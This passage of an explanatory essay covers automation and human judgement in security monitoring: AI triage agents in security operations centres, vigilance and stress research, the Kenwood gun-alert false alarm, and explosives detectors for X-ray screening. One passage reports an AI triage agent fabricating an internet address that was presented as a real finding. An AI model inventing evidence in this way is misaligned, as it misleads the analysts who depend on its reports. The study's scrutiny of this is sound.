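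Here, people clearly added something to a machine's alert. However, someone could write that fact into the agent's instructions in one sentence, and the analysts were already editing those instructions to suit their own habits. Knowledge that analysts cannot put into words is harder to transfer. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees real alerts from their own centre. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. They may have relied on experience they could not describe, or some may have guessed well.

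Analysts caught at least some of the agent's errors. In one case, the agent made up an internet address that looked just like a real finding, and an analyst discovered this by asking where the address had come from. Analysts had been reluctant to use the agent until the researchers made it attach screenshots of the original records, which the language model could not fabricate.

The published counts also imply that analysts agreed with all 38 verdicts of "harmless". Either the agent was right every time or the analysts missed its errors, as automation bias would lead them to do. Nobody independently rechecked the cases, and for security this is the most important gap in the study, because an attack labelled harmless does more damage than a harmless event labelled suspicious.

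The three main users estimated that the agent saved them 30–50% of their time. Their median times from opening a case to closing it were 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. Before using the agent, the fastest had estimated about 15 minutes for an ordinary case. The slowest had estimated 8 minutes for a routine case and 20–30 for a complex one, so the records do not clearly show a saving for that analyst. Analysts also chose which cases to give the agent, and may have picked those it handled well.

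IT Brief UK reports a randomised trial in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, assigned 148 participants to investigate simulated alerts with or without AI help and scored them against experts' answers. The AI group was faster and more accurate. Dropzone AI, a member of the Alliance, supported the project, although the Alliance says the company did not influence the content. The trial is better evidence that such tools can save time than analysts' estimates are, but simulated alerts leave out most of the local knowledge that analysts need to judge real ones.

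### Agents that close alerts unseen

An assistant that prepares evidence shortens each review, but a person still sees every alert. An agent that closes alerts by itself reduces the number of reviews. Suppose three of the 600 daily alerts in the invented centre are real. Suppose also that an assistant cuts a review from ten minutes to seven, and that an autonomous agent closes 80% of alerts and is wrong in one closure in 1,000.

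| | No AI | Assistant | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that people review per day | 600 | 600 | 120 |
| Analysts needed on duty | 17 | 12 | 4 |
| Real alerts closed unseen per day | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |

False alarms make up 99.9% of the alerts the agent closes, but it also closes a real alert about every other day, which amounts to 16% of all real alerts. These mistakes may do less harm than that percentage suggests, because an intrusion can set off several alerts and an analyst may see another of them. The agent may also save analysts less work than the number of closed alerts suggests, because the 120 alerts left for them are likely to be the difficult ones.

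The agent should be compared with the centre's current practice. If the understaffed team of 15 leaves a random 60 alerts unread each day, it misses 0.3 real alerts a day on average. An agent would miss fewer only if fewer than one in 1,600 of its closures were wrong. However, it would also let the same 15 analysts spend 45 minutes instead of ten on each of the remaining 120 alerts, and they might catch attacks they would otherwise have missed.

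Vendors increasingly market autonomous products for this work, but Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that there is little research on how practitioners use them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 practitioners, identified over-reliance on language models as a central concern.

Conklin and colleagues propose varying an AI agent's independence with the operator's workload. Their design is for a submarine, where one sailor would monitor a network of nearly 1,000 devices while also helping to track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. Software would estimate the sailor's workload from the boat's depth, the number of vessels nearby and how often the boat manoeuvres. During a torpedo attack, the AI would handle minor alerts alone. More alerts would reach the sailor when the boat was connected to outside networks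 and so more exposed to intruders.

Conklin and colleagues recognise that this could teach the sailor to approve whatever the AI does, so their proposal requires a log of every alert the AI handles alone and regular human review of a sample. They have not tested the design, which assumes that the boat's situation predicts how well a person reviews alerts. They describe this central assumption as a hypothesis.

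Checking a sample also takes a long time when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent is wrong in fewer than one closure in 1,000, a centre would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen closures and find no errors. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours. The invented centre would spend four hours a day rechecking 5% of the agent's closures, and would take 125 days to reach 3,000. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the agent would wrongly close about 60 real alerts in that time.

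## What makes the work stressful

Working in a centre that receives more alerts than its analysts can read is obviously stressful. People in experiments also find it tiring and unpleasant to watch screens on which nothing happens, even though this looks more restful. Psychologists usually treat stress as the result of a person's judgement that a situation demands more than they can cope with. Two guards on the same quiet night shift can therefore have different levels of stress, and this difference cannot be seen in the shift log.

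### How researchers measure stress

Much of the research uses the Dundee Stress State Questionnaire, which people fill in just before and after a task. Its ten scales form three groups (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003, *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*). Distress combines tension, unpleasant mood and a lack of confidence and control. Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration. Worry covers self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts about the task or private matters.

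*Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors in Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a study of simulated drone operations, describes a short stress questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I felt tense" for distress, "I was determined to succeed" for engagement and "I reflected about myself" for worry. The Short Stress State Questionnaire, which researchers have used with baggage screeners, covers the same three states with 24 items. A single stress score would hide useful differences between these states. A guard may lose interest during a dull night without feeling distressed, while an operator who has just followed a knife attack on camera may be both distressed and fully engaged.

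These questionnaires measure a passing state. In figures from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, people's tension scores six months apart had a correlation of only 0.23, so a bad score after one shift only weakly predicts how the same person will feel half a year later. *Underload on the Road*, an article on partly automated driving, points out that ratings given after a session also depend on memory and miss any ups and downs during it.

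The NASA Task Load Index measures workload, which is related to stress but distinct from it. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, as well as their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. In its simplest form, the overall score is the average of the six ratings, with performance reversed so that a higher number means worse performance. Very different jobs can therefore get the same score, as when a tedious watch rates 80 for frustration and 20 for time pressure and a hectic one has those ratings swapped. *Viewing the Workload of Vigilance* adds that the index does not identify which mental resources a task uses, so a designer cannot use it to decide whether to reduce the demands on the operator's eyes or memory.

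Researchers can record heart rate, sweating or brain activity throughout a watch, which avoids the problems of memory and self-report. However, a fast heartbeat may come from fear, concentration, pleasure or climbing stairs, and neither heart rate nor sweating reliably tracks how well people detect signals. The speed of blood flow to the brain, measured with ultrasound (transcranial Doppler sonography), seems to track detection more closely. In several laboratory studies, the two changed together during a watch. Blood flow speed is evidence about mental effort, but it does not show whether the person is unhappy.

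### The argument that watching is hard work

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008), in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, reviewed four kinds of evidence that watching for rare events is demanding and stressful. They presented it as evidence against the long-held view that the work is dull but undemanding, and that too little stimulation causes the vigilance decrement.

Researchers have compared two types of monitoring task. In one, the display shows everything the observer needs for the decision, such as two lines to compare. In the other, the observer must compare the display with a remembered standard, as a guard does when deciding whether a corridor looks the way it did ten minutes ago. Warm and his co-authors argue that the results support resource theory, which holds that watching uses up a limited supply of attention.

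They also cite workload ratings, which are high and increase when a task requires more mental processing, and ultrasound studies that link changes in blood flow to the decline in performance. Finally, watching lowers engagement and raises distress, and both effects are larger when the task is harder. This last result is the strongest evidence against the older view, because if distress came only from having too little to do, a more demanding task should relieve it.

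In an experiment by Grier and colleagues, who included all three of the later reviewers, 64 students did this kind of monitoring for 50 minutes, each alone in a dim, soundproof booth. They acted as inspectors in an electronics factory. Pictures of parts appeared 20 times a minute for a fifth of a second each, and one part in 20 was defective. The students had handed in their watches and phones, and knew only that the task would take no more than 90 minutes.

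Half of the students rated their workload, and the average was near the upper end of the scale. The others filled in the Dundee questionnaire before and after the watch. Beforehand, their scores were close to those of a large British reference sample. Afterwards, they were more distressed and less engaged than that sample. Their overall worry was about normal, but their average score for preoccupation with how well they were doing had risen from 0.20 standard deviations below the reference sample to 0.56 above it.

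Another group of students sorted playing cards by suit and reported far less workload and distress. But they sorted for only four minutes, and the researchers included the task to check that the questionnaires could detect a difference. Nobody did 50 minutes of busy, varied work under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the strain came from looking for rare defects and how much from sitting in a booth without a clock.

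Other studies suggest that "hard" slightly overstates how demanding typical monitoring is. Szalma, Warm and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress*, found that workload was only in the middle of the scale during a 40-minute watch, although frustration rose steadily and participants became more stressed. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, a study of patient monitoring, cites a meta-analysis in which workload averaged 52 out of 100 across 174 monitoring-type tasks. Half of those tasks scored between 40 and 63. Driving a car averaged about 42. People therefore seem to find monitoring moderately demanding, and more demanding than it looks to an observer.

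Distress may also affect security. In a simulation in which participants monitored several surveillance drones with automated help, Wohleber et al. (2019) found that people who reported high distress performed worse in the more demanding conditions. Personality traits did not predict performance. The direction of cause is uncertain, because distress can impair attention and people can become distressed when they know they are doing badly.

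### An hour at the X-ray screen, with and without a choice

In the one-hour simulation and the four-month airport study, screeners' detection did not decline in longer sessions, except when the airport was busy. Both studies also used the Short Stress State Questionnaire, and the results appear to conflict.

| | Simulation (2020) | Airport study (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Longer sessions | 60 minutes, no breaks | Up to 60 minutes, average 35 |
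| Comparison group | Ten-minute break after every 20 minutes | About 20 minutes at a time |
| Could screeners in the longer sessions stop early? | No | Yes |
| Distress in the longer sessions | Higher | No significant difference |
| Worry | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Engagement in the longer sessions | No significant difference | Higher |

Sterchi, who worked on both studies, calls the increase in distress in the simulation small. It may be small in points on the questionnaire, but it is fairly large compared with the differences between individual screeners. For two groups of similar size, the gap between their averages in standard deviations is roughly

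2 × √(F / df) = 2 × √(9.17 / 66) ≈ 0.75,

where F is the published test statistic for the effect of breaks and df is its error degrees of freedom. Psychologists would usually call that a medium to large effect.

The cause of the extra distress among screeners without breaks is less certain. The screeners filled in the questionnaire only after the task, so there was no starting level to compare with, although random assignment makes a large initial difference between the groups unlikely. If they answered straight after the last image, those with breaks had worked for 20 minutes since their last rest and the others for 60, so the extra distress might have disappeared after a short rest.

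Some of the stress may have preceded the long session. Screeners without breaks decided faster on bags that contained a threat than screeners with breaks did, even in the first 20 minutes, when both groups had done the same amount of work. Buser and colleagues suggest that knowing no break was coming may have caused some stress. Reaction times are weak evidence of that, but the idea fits a definition of distress that includes a lack of control.

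At the airport, 21 screeners in the study group and 19 in the control group answered the questionnaire up to five times over the 18 weeks. The published statistics slightly favour the study group, which worked the longer sessions. Based on these statistics, if one screener were picked at random from each group, the one from the control group would have reported more distress about 66% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. The one from the study group would have reported more engagement about 72% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance. The study group had these results despite inspecting more images, an average of about 13,100 per screener compared with 7,800 in the control group.

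Buser and colleagues suggest three reasons for the higher engagement. Sitting away from the checkpoint may have helped people recover, being free to stop may have motivated them, or they may have been more aware that they were contributing to research. Both groups worked in the same remote room, so the room can explain the difference only if longer stays there bring more relief. Taking part in a trial of something new could well have raised people's interest. If so, the effect should have faded over the four months, but the comparison averages each person's answers, so it cannot show a change.

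Autonomy best explains why the two studies differ, and theories of work design have long held that control over one's work increases engagement. Screeners recorded using their freedom to stop in only about one session in nine, but knowing they could stop may have been enough to increase their engagement.

The freedom to stop also made sessions shorter. They averaged 35 minutes, close to the roughly 32 minutes that screeners called the best length in the final survey. The airport study may therefore show only that 35 minutes at the screen is not too long, which does not contradict the finding that a compulsory hour is unpleasant. To separate the effect of choice from that of duration, an airport could pair each screener who is free to stop with a colleague who must stop at the same moment, so that both work equally long but only one chooses when to stop.

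### Noise and passengers

The comparison of lane and remote screening that CASRA summarised comes from *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments* (Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2024). The same people worked in both places, so the comparison was not skewed by assigning the best screeners to the remote room. Noise at a European airport averaged 65 decibels at the checkpoint and 32 in the remote room. The checkpoint was therefore about ten times as loud, by the usual rule that perceived loudness doubles with every ten decibels. Screeners there also had impatient passengers standing a few steps away.

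The hit rate for projected threats was 1.14 percentage points higher in the remote room, which means about 9% fewer misses. Latscha and colleagues did not measure stress, so it is only one possible explanation. The rooms may also have differed in other ways, such as lighting.

Decision times suggest a more specific explanation. Remote screeners were quicker to report the threats they detected and slower to clear bags when they missed a threat. This pattern is typical of people who have become more willing to report a threat. Screeners who can see the queue know whom an unnecessary search will delay, and may clear bags they are unsure about. Field research has also found that screeners speed up when queues are long. Passengers could therefore affect security by making screeners reluctant to delay them, even if the screeners do not feel distressed.

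The evidence for noise alone is weaker. In one simulated screening task, background speech slowed people down but had no significant effect on their hit rate. Hit rates also fell at about the same pace in the lane and the remote room, at least in the sessions of up to 25 minutes that the researchers analysed. If noise gradually wore screeners out, the gap between the two places should have widened during a session.

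### Violent footage

A camera operator may watch an assault as it happens and then replay it several times for the police. The closest evidence on the effects comes from Birze et al., who studied criminal justice professionals who handle video evidence of violent crime after the event. They watched disturbing material repeatedly and at length, had few established ways to protect themselves, and described lasting effects. The researchers argue that pictures and sound bring staff emotionally close to violence they could once keep at a distance.

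Limited research suggests that police analysts and investigators who work with traumatic material have a higher risk of burnout and secondary trauma. Secondary trauma is distress that comes from dealing with other people's traumatic experiences or with material about them.

It is hard to say how far this applies to control rooms. An investigator usually knows what a file contains before opening it, but an operator may have no warning. The operator can also still send help, which might be a comfort if it arrives in time but might make the memory worse if it does not.

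Comparing exposed and unexposed staff at a single point in time can mislead, because people who cope badly with violent images may avoid such jobs or leave them early. The comparison would then understate the harm the work does. The College of Policing's *A prospective longitudinal study of the impact of exposure to traumatic material* has a better design. It sets out to follow exposed staff and a control group for 18 months, with questionnaires or interviews at the start and every six months. The starting measurement lets researchers see whether the same people get worse.

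Automated detection could reduce or increase operators' exposure to violent footage. Software that finds the relevant half-minute of a recording spares an operator from searching hours of it. But a fight detector running on 500 cameras will flag many fights that nobody would have seen on a video wall. A single operator who has to confirm all of those alerts may see more violence in a week than a guard used to see in a year.

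### Responsibility without authority

Operators often have to rely on other people to act on what they see. Papale (2023), in *The role and impact of CCTV operators*, interviewed 15 operators in Cape Town's municipal camera control centres. Papale describes problems including slow responses from law enforcement, poor relations with the national police, faulty equipment, power cuts, staff shortages and job dissatisfaction. Operators there must spot crimes, but they cannot dispatch police cars, and a power cut can shut off the cameras.

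Fifteen interviews in one city can show what troubles operators but not how much stress each problem causes. Slow police responses still matter as a source of stress, because they leave an operator watching a robbery continue after reporting it. Better detection would not solve this problem. If software doubled the number of robberies operators noticed but the number of police cars stayed the same, operators would watch more robberies go unanswered.

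Taking away people's authority can sometimes relieve stress if it also takes away their responsibility. When a checkpoint refers explosives alerts automatically, screeners cannot cancel them, so they cannot cancel one by mistake. Operators are likely to find it more stressful to have to approve a machine's decision with too little time or information to judge it, and then take the blame for the result.

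### Working under constant measurement

Baggage screeners' mistakes are measured closely, with every projected threat counting towards their record. This may reduce stress as well as cause it. Grier and colleagues list feedback as something that might make watching less demanding and less stressful, since people in their experiment became increasingly preoccupied with whether they were doing well. Screeners whose hits are regularly confirmed have less reason to wonder how they are doing.

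Measurement becomes a burden when the score depends too much on luck. According to Latscha and colleagues, airports usually analyse projection results only for screeners who have seen at least 20 projections in six months. Suppose an airport requires a hit rate of 75%, and a good screener detects 85% of projections in the long run. With 20 projections, the screener falls below the minimum by missing six or more. The probability of that is

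1 − Σ C(20, k) × 0.15ᵏ × 0.85²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.07,

where the sum runs over k = 0 to 5 misses and C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 20 projections. About one good screener in 15 would therefore fail by chance in each such period. With 100 projections, the risk would be well under 1%. An unlucky screener has no way of telling bad luck from declining skill, and may have to take extra training for a problem that does not exist.

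Other workplaces use measures that operators control even less. Papale discusses the number of incidents that Cape Town's operators had to record, which depends partly on how much crime happens in front of the cameras. Some cyber security centres count closed cases, which penalises analysts who investigate difficult alerts properly. The two X-ray studies cannot show how stressful people find these measures, because screeners in every group received feedback on their hits and misses.

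### Burnout among cyber security analysts

Burnout is a lasting condition that develops under prolonged stress at work. People with burnout are exhausted, feel detached from or cynical about their job, and believe that they achieve little. A questionnaire about the past hour cannot identify it, because an analyst may be rested and have an easy shift during an otherwise miserable year.

There are good reasons to expect burnout in security operations centres. Overload tires analysts, and a long run of harmless alerts and repetitive lookups can make them cynical. Their successes are also hard to see, because an attack stopped early looks like any other closed case, yet they may be blamed for an attack that gets through.

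These reasons do not show how common burnout is. A survey that asks analysts whether they feel burned out records their opinion at one moment, and the result depends on who replies. Exhausted analysts may be keen to complain or too busy to answer, and those who have already resigned are missing. Companies that sell automation also benefit from a high figure. Repeating a full burnout questionnaire with the same analysts over a year or more, including those who leave, would give better evidence.

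Even a well-measured high rate of stress would not prove that alerts were responsible, because night shifts, understaffing, poor managers and fear of a serious breach could also cause it. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare centres that differ in alert volume but are similar in those other respects, or follow one centre as its alert volume changes.

### Does AI raise or lower stress?

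Sellers of automation, such as Hill, say it makes the work more pleasant, and the laboratory research gives that claim some support. If sustained watching is stressful because it takes effort, a machine that does the watching should help. Grier and colleagues suggested that reliable warnings of impending trouble might lower workload and stress.

Reliable warnings are hard to achieve in security, where most alerts are false. An unreliable detector can leave the operator with two jobs, watching the scene and checking the machine. In the drone simulation by Wohleber et al., accuracy on the more demanding task declined over time, especially when the automation was less reliable, and participants depended on the automation less as the session went on. These changes in performance and behaviour make it plausible that a poor detector adds strain, but a stress rating would be needed to show it.

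Better displays can make monitoring feel easier. In the patient monitoring research, conventional monitors received an average workload score of 54.6, while displays designed to make a patient's condition easier to grasp received 40.2, about a quarter less. This may not apply to detectors, because a display only changes how a patient's condition is presented, whereas a detector makes a judgement that somebody may have to overrule. An operator's workload score could also fall while their distress rises, for example if they have less to do but more responsibility.

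Analysts' own impressions are weaker evidence. The main users of the AI agent at the university security centre thought it saved them time, but people can save time without feeling less stressed. The X-ray studies measured stress or performance more carefully, but they varied breaks, session lengths and rooms, and none compared the same screeners before and after an airport introduced a detector.

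A company with several control rooms could make that comparison by introducing a detector at one site after another, in random order. Operators at every site would fill in a short stress questionnaire after some shifts, starting months before the first installation. The sites still waiting for the detector would show whether stress was changing for other reasons. The company should report distress and engagement separately, because an operator whose software handles almost everything may become calmer but also lose interest in the job.

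The result would probably depend on how managers used the time the software saved. If the invented centre introduced the autonomous agent and kept all 15 analysts, they could investigate each remaining alert properly and take a break afterwards. If it kept only the four it needed, they would have about as little time per alert as before and would no longer have the easy cases that gave them a rest between hard ones.

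## How a cancelled alert still brought armed police

Having time to judge an alert helps little if the judgement never reaches the people who act on the alert. On 20 October 2025, safety staff in Baltimore County, Maryland, took about two minutes to decide, correctly, that a gun alert from Kenwood High School was false, and they cancelled it. Armed police arrived 17 minutes later and handcuffed a 16-year-old student, Taki Allen, who had been holding a bag of crisps.

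The detector, Gun Detect, was made by the Virginia company Omnilert and searches footage from ordinary school cameras for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that when the software's score passes a threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the images before they go to the school district. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) sets out the next steps. Trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert. The department notifies the police if an alert is validated, and nobody is supposed to do anything further if it is cancelled. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

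A system has a human in the loop when a person must confirm a machine's decision, or may stop it, before it takes effect. Baltimore County had two such checks in a row, one at Omnilert and one in the district, and the second was correct.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Omnilert's reviewers saw an image of a student holding something and could either dismiss the detection or forward it. They were not at the school and presumably did not know that the students in view were football players waiting for a lift home. They forwarded the detection, and the district logged the alert at 19:04.

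By 19:06, the district's executive director of school safety, a safety manager and a police department official who works with schools had examined the alert and cancelled it. They were responsible for deciding whether the district would call the police, and they had decided against it. They apparently did not know that Kenwood's principal had not yet read their decision.

The principal received the alert as a text message, followed its link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The principal had no authority to validate an alert but could still telephone a colleague. At 19:17, 11 minutes after the cancellation, the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to The Baltimore Banner, the principal later told state investigators about watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police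 before noticing the cancellation.

The district's timeline does not show whether the resource officer had seen the cancellation. Because school hours were over, the officer called the local police precinct. The first patrol officer arrived at 19:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". The patrol officers could decide how to approach the students and whether to draw their guns, but that description did not mention that the sighting came from software or that three people had since looked at the images and found no threat.

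With each handover, people received less of the evidence and no indication that the alert was in doubt. The safety staff had pictures to examine and knew that a detector had picked them out, but the patrol officers had only what sounded like an eyewitness report. The principal's call may also have looked like independent confirmation, although it rested entirely on the detection that the safety staff had already rejected. One sign of danger at Kenwood could therefore be mistaken for two, whereas officers at Y-12 failed to connect two separate signs of a break-in.

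The principal's decision to call an officer is hard to fault, because the gun alert looked live and people could have died during a delay if the gun had been real. But a false alarm is far more serious at a school than at an airport, where a passenger loses three minutes, because officers who expect a gun may shoot someone who makes a sudden movement.

### The inspector general's findings

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system, and published its findings in November 2025. The software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an object that stuck out slightly past the fingers at about hip height. An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag was also a factor.

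The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The cancellation arrived as a separate text message, which investigators found was easy to overlook while enlarging the image on a phone. They also found that the school system loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The district could therefore cancel its own alert but had no reliable way to call back a police response that had started outside its procedure.

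Officials told the investigators that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The investigators could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the system and had given no individual training.

The office recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that senior school staff and police train together on the procedure twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained all administrators that November.

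A little arithmetic supports the advice on recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 15 will do so is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%,

compared with about 5% for five recipients. The 1% is invented, and extra recipients can also catch mistakes. Any of the ten in the police department might have stopped the response if somebody there had been responsible for checking new calls against cancelled alerts. Without that responsibility, a longer list mostly adds people who can set off a response by accident.

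The app may help more than the training because it can show that an alert is no longer active, whereas a text message stays on the phone unchanged. Training can teach principals to check for a cancellation, but they would have to remember to check while believing that a student has a gun.

The inspector general's office also examined complaints that the software targets students of colour, and found no bias. It noted that the software analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. This does not rule out bias, because such a detector can still make more mistakes with dark skin or with the lighting at particular schools. Comparing false alarm rates between groups of students would be a better test. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, still believes that race played a part, and has questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if the students had been white.

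### What the 96% and the 1% mean

According to the investigation, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts it forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required police notification. At those rates, 400 of every 10,000 initial detections would reach the district, and fewer than four would require police notification.

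The students who later sued over the Kenwood incident say the investigation found that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that the findings were more specific, and that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that flags a convincing replica has done what its buyer wants, even if staff then resolve the alert without the police. Such alerts resemble benign triggers in cyber security, where the detection is correct but the event is harmless.

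Staff also decide whether to notify police, so a notification does not establish what the student was holding. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in the same county because of another Omnilert false alarm (Gwilliam, 2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*). Some of the alerts that led to a police response were therefore wrong too. The positive predictive value of the forwarded alerts was probably below 1% if only real guns count as correct, and higher if replicas also count, though the published figures are not enough to tell by how much.

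The volume of alerts matters as much as the percentages. The Baltimore County system has produced thousands of forwarded alerts since 2023. Suppose there were 4,000 in two years, spread evenly over the district's 165 schools. The central safety staff would have judged five or six a day, while a principal who received only their own school's alerts would have seen about one a month. The staff who cancelled the Kenwood alert would therefore have had far more practice than the principal who acted on it. If one cancellation in 1,000 went unnoticed, as this one did, police would have responded to about four cancelled alerts in those two years, compared with fewer than 40 alerts that justified a call.

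### What the students allege

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

Their account of the police stop is more detailed than the official timeline. They describe at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn, who handcuffed and searched all four of them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). One officer explained afterwards, "It's the Omnilert." Another thanked them for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

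The students' lawyers allege in *Omnilert*, a web page about the case from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, that Omnilert's reviewers missed the software's mistake. The company has maintained that the system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and sending it for human review. The lawyers also allege that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot from the alert without checking whether the alert was still active, and that the officer forwarded the screenshot to the police. The district's timeline mentions only that the principal reported the alert. If the lawyers are right, the police had an image they could have examined themselves, but cancelling the alert could not have changed their copy.

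The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), adds that the system gave a 90% probability of a gun. If that were a true probability, nine out of ten alerts with the same score would involve a gun. That is hard to believe in a district where fewer than one forwarded alert in 100 required a call to the police. The score more likely reflects how closely an object resembles a gun, without accounting for how rarely students carry one, and a principal who reads "90%" has no reason to correct for that.

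The students accuse officials of using the technology "with no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools*). That goes too far, since the district had a procedure for judging alerts and its safety staff followed it. The inspector general's findings are more consistent with the lawyers' narrower complaint that officials lacked adequate ways to stop a cancelled alert from causing a police response.

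The lawyers want police dispatch systems to log cancellations automatically, and dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. They also want officers to know when a call began with an AI alert, and designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. With automatic logging, the precinct would have received the safety staff's decision even though the principal had overlooked it. The override rule addresses a different weakness, since a principal who had read the cancellation and disagreed with it could still have called the police.

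Making cancellations binding is also risky, because reviewers will sometimes cancel a correct alert. A principal who sees a gun through a window must still be free to call the police, whatever the reviewers have decided. The principal would be reporting new evidence, whereas the caller at 19:17 was relaying an image the reviewers had already judged.

### A shooting without an alert

Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a gun its detector allegedly missed. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, grazed another student, Antonyous Henin, and then shot himself. Landymore reports that Henin has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, which installed and maintained the detector there. Henin alleges that the system was running but did not detect the handgun before the shooting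 began.

The system did react a little later, to the guns of the police officers who ran into the building, according to *It flagged a bag of chips. It missed the gun*, an article by the school safety campaigner Max Schachter, published by Safe Schools for Alex. Omnilert's chief executive has said that the attacker's weapon was not visible from the camera's position, so the software did not fail to recognise a gun. Both statements can be true. This shooting would not count as a miss in a hit rate measured only on guns in plain view, but a school needs to know what share of all guns brought onto its premises the system will detect before anyone fires. Henin alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit its product.

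No reviewer could have corrected this failure, because the gun raised no alert, and Omnilert's monitoring staff and the school's safety staff see only what the software marks, as in alarm-only viewing. If the gun was out of the camera's sight, a lower threshold would not have helped either and would only have produced more alerts like the one at Kenwood.

Some detectors are meant to find weapons that cameras cannot see. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania tested one called Wi-AI, which uses sensors near the entrances to measure how people and their belongings disturb Wi-Fi signals. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reports that the system kept mistaking binders, metal water bottles and battery packs for weapons. The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but superintendent Mark Holtzman said it was "not near 95%." CurvePoint, the developer, replied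 that Hempfield was a test site and that the company does not yet support operational use anywhere.

Even 95% would have been a poor target. If 1,000 unarmed students arrive each morning and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, staff have 50 false alerts to handle before the first lesson. Hempfield did not yet depend on Wi-AI, so it could reject all of the system's alerts by switching it off. The school kept its walk-through weapons detector and will get a refund for Wi-AI.

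## Which security decisions automation can take over

The gun detectors at Kenwood and Hempfield performed badly, but spotting a gun is only one of the decisions security staff make. They also recognise kinds of threat they have never seen, work out what a person intends, judge whether an odd event is normal for the place, and choose a response. Automation may be able to replace human judgement in some of these decisions but not others. In at least one of them, professional screeners have done worse than the machine they were supervising.

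### Searching every bag with an explosives alert

Automation can take over the decision whether to search a bag that triggers an explosives alert. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, tested this with screeners from two international airports. Some worked without a detector, some could overrule its alerts on screen, and some worked with automatic referral. Automatic referral detected more explosives than either alternative. It also produced slightly more false alarms, though the researchers thought an airport could cope with them.

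How much a detector helped depended on the screener's experience. Experienced screeners already found complete bombs well, so the detector improved only their detection of bare explosives. Screeners in their first year improved substantially at both. An airport with many recent recruits therefore has more to gain from a detector.

Huegli and colleagues made the task harder by building every bomb into an electronic device. Screeners normally recognise a bomb by its parts, such as the battery, detonator and wires, but a laptop is full of similar parts. Many airports would like passengers to leave their electronics in their bags because queues then move faster. The experiment tested whether screeners could still find the bombs. The 98 professionals each inspected 384 images, 16 of which contained a bomb. The detector marked 12 of these and had a false alarm rate of 9%.

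| | Electronics in separate trays | Electronics left in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts that screeners cancelled | 42% | 54% |
| False alerts that screeners cancelled | 87% | 92% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs that screener and detector found together | 54% | 39% |
| Bombs found if staff searched every marked bag | 85% | 80% |

The last two rows follow from the others and the detector's 75% hit rate. In both groups, screener and detector together found fewer bombs than the detector had marked. The last row is a projection that assumes a search always finds the bomb and screeners would inspect unmarked bags as they did in the experiment.

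The screeners could partly tell correct alerts from false ones. When bags contained electronics, they upheld 46% of correct alerts but only 8% of false ones, which avoided many searches. If one bag in 10,000 held such a bomb, searching every marked bag would add about 830 searches per 10,000 bags and find 0.4 more bombs, or one for every 2,000 additional searches. Staffing is also an obstacle, since this detector would mark about 9% of bags, nearly twice the share that a checkpoint can probably search without extra staff.

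Huegli and colleagues conclude that passengers can leave electronics in their bags if staff search every bag that triggers an explosives alert. They still want screeners to inspect every image, because screeners found some of the bombs that the detector missed. The evidence therefore supports keeping screeners but no longer letting them cancel explosives alerts.

### Bags that nobody looks at

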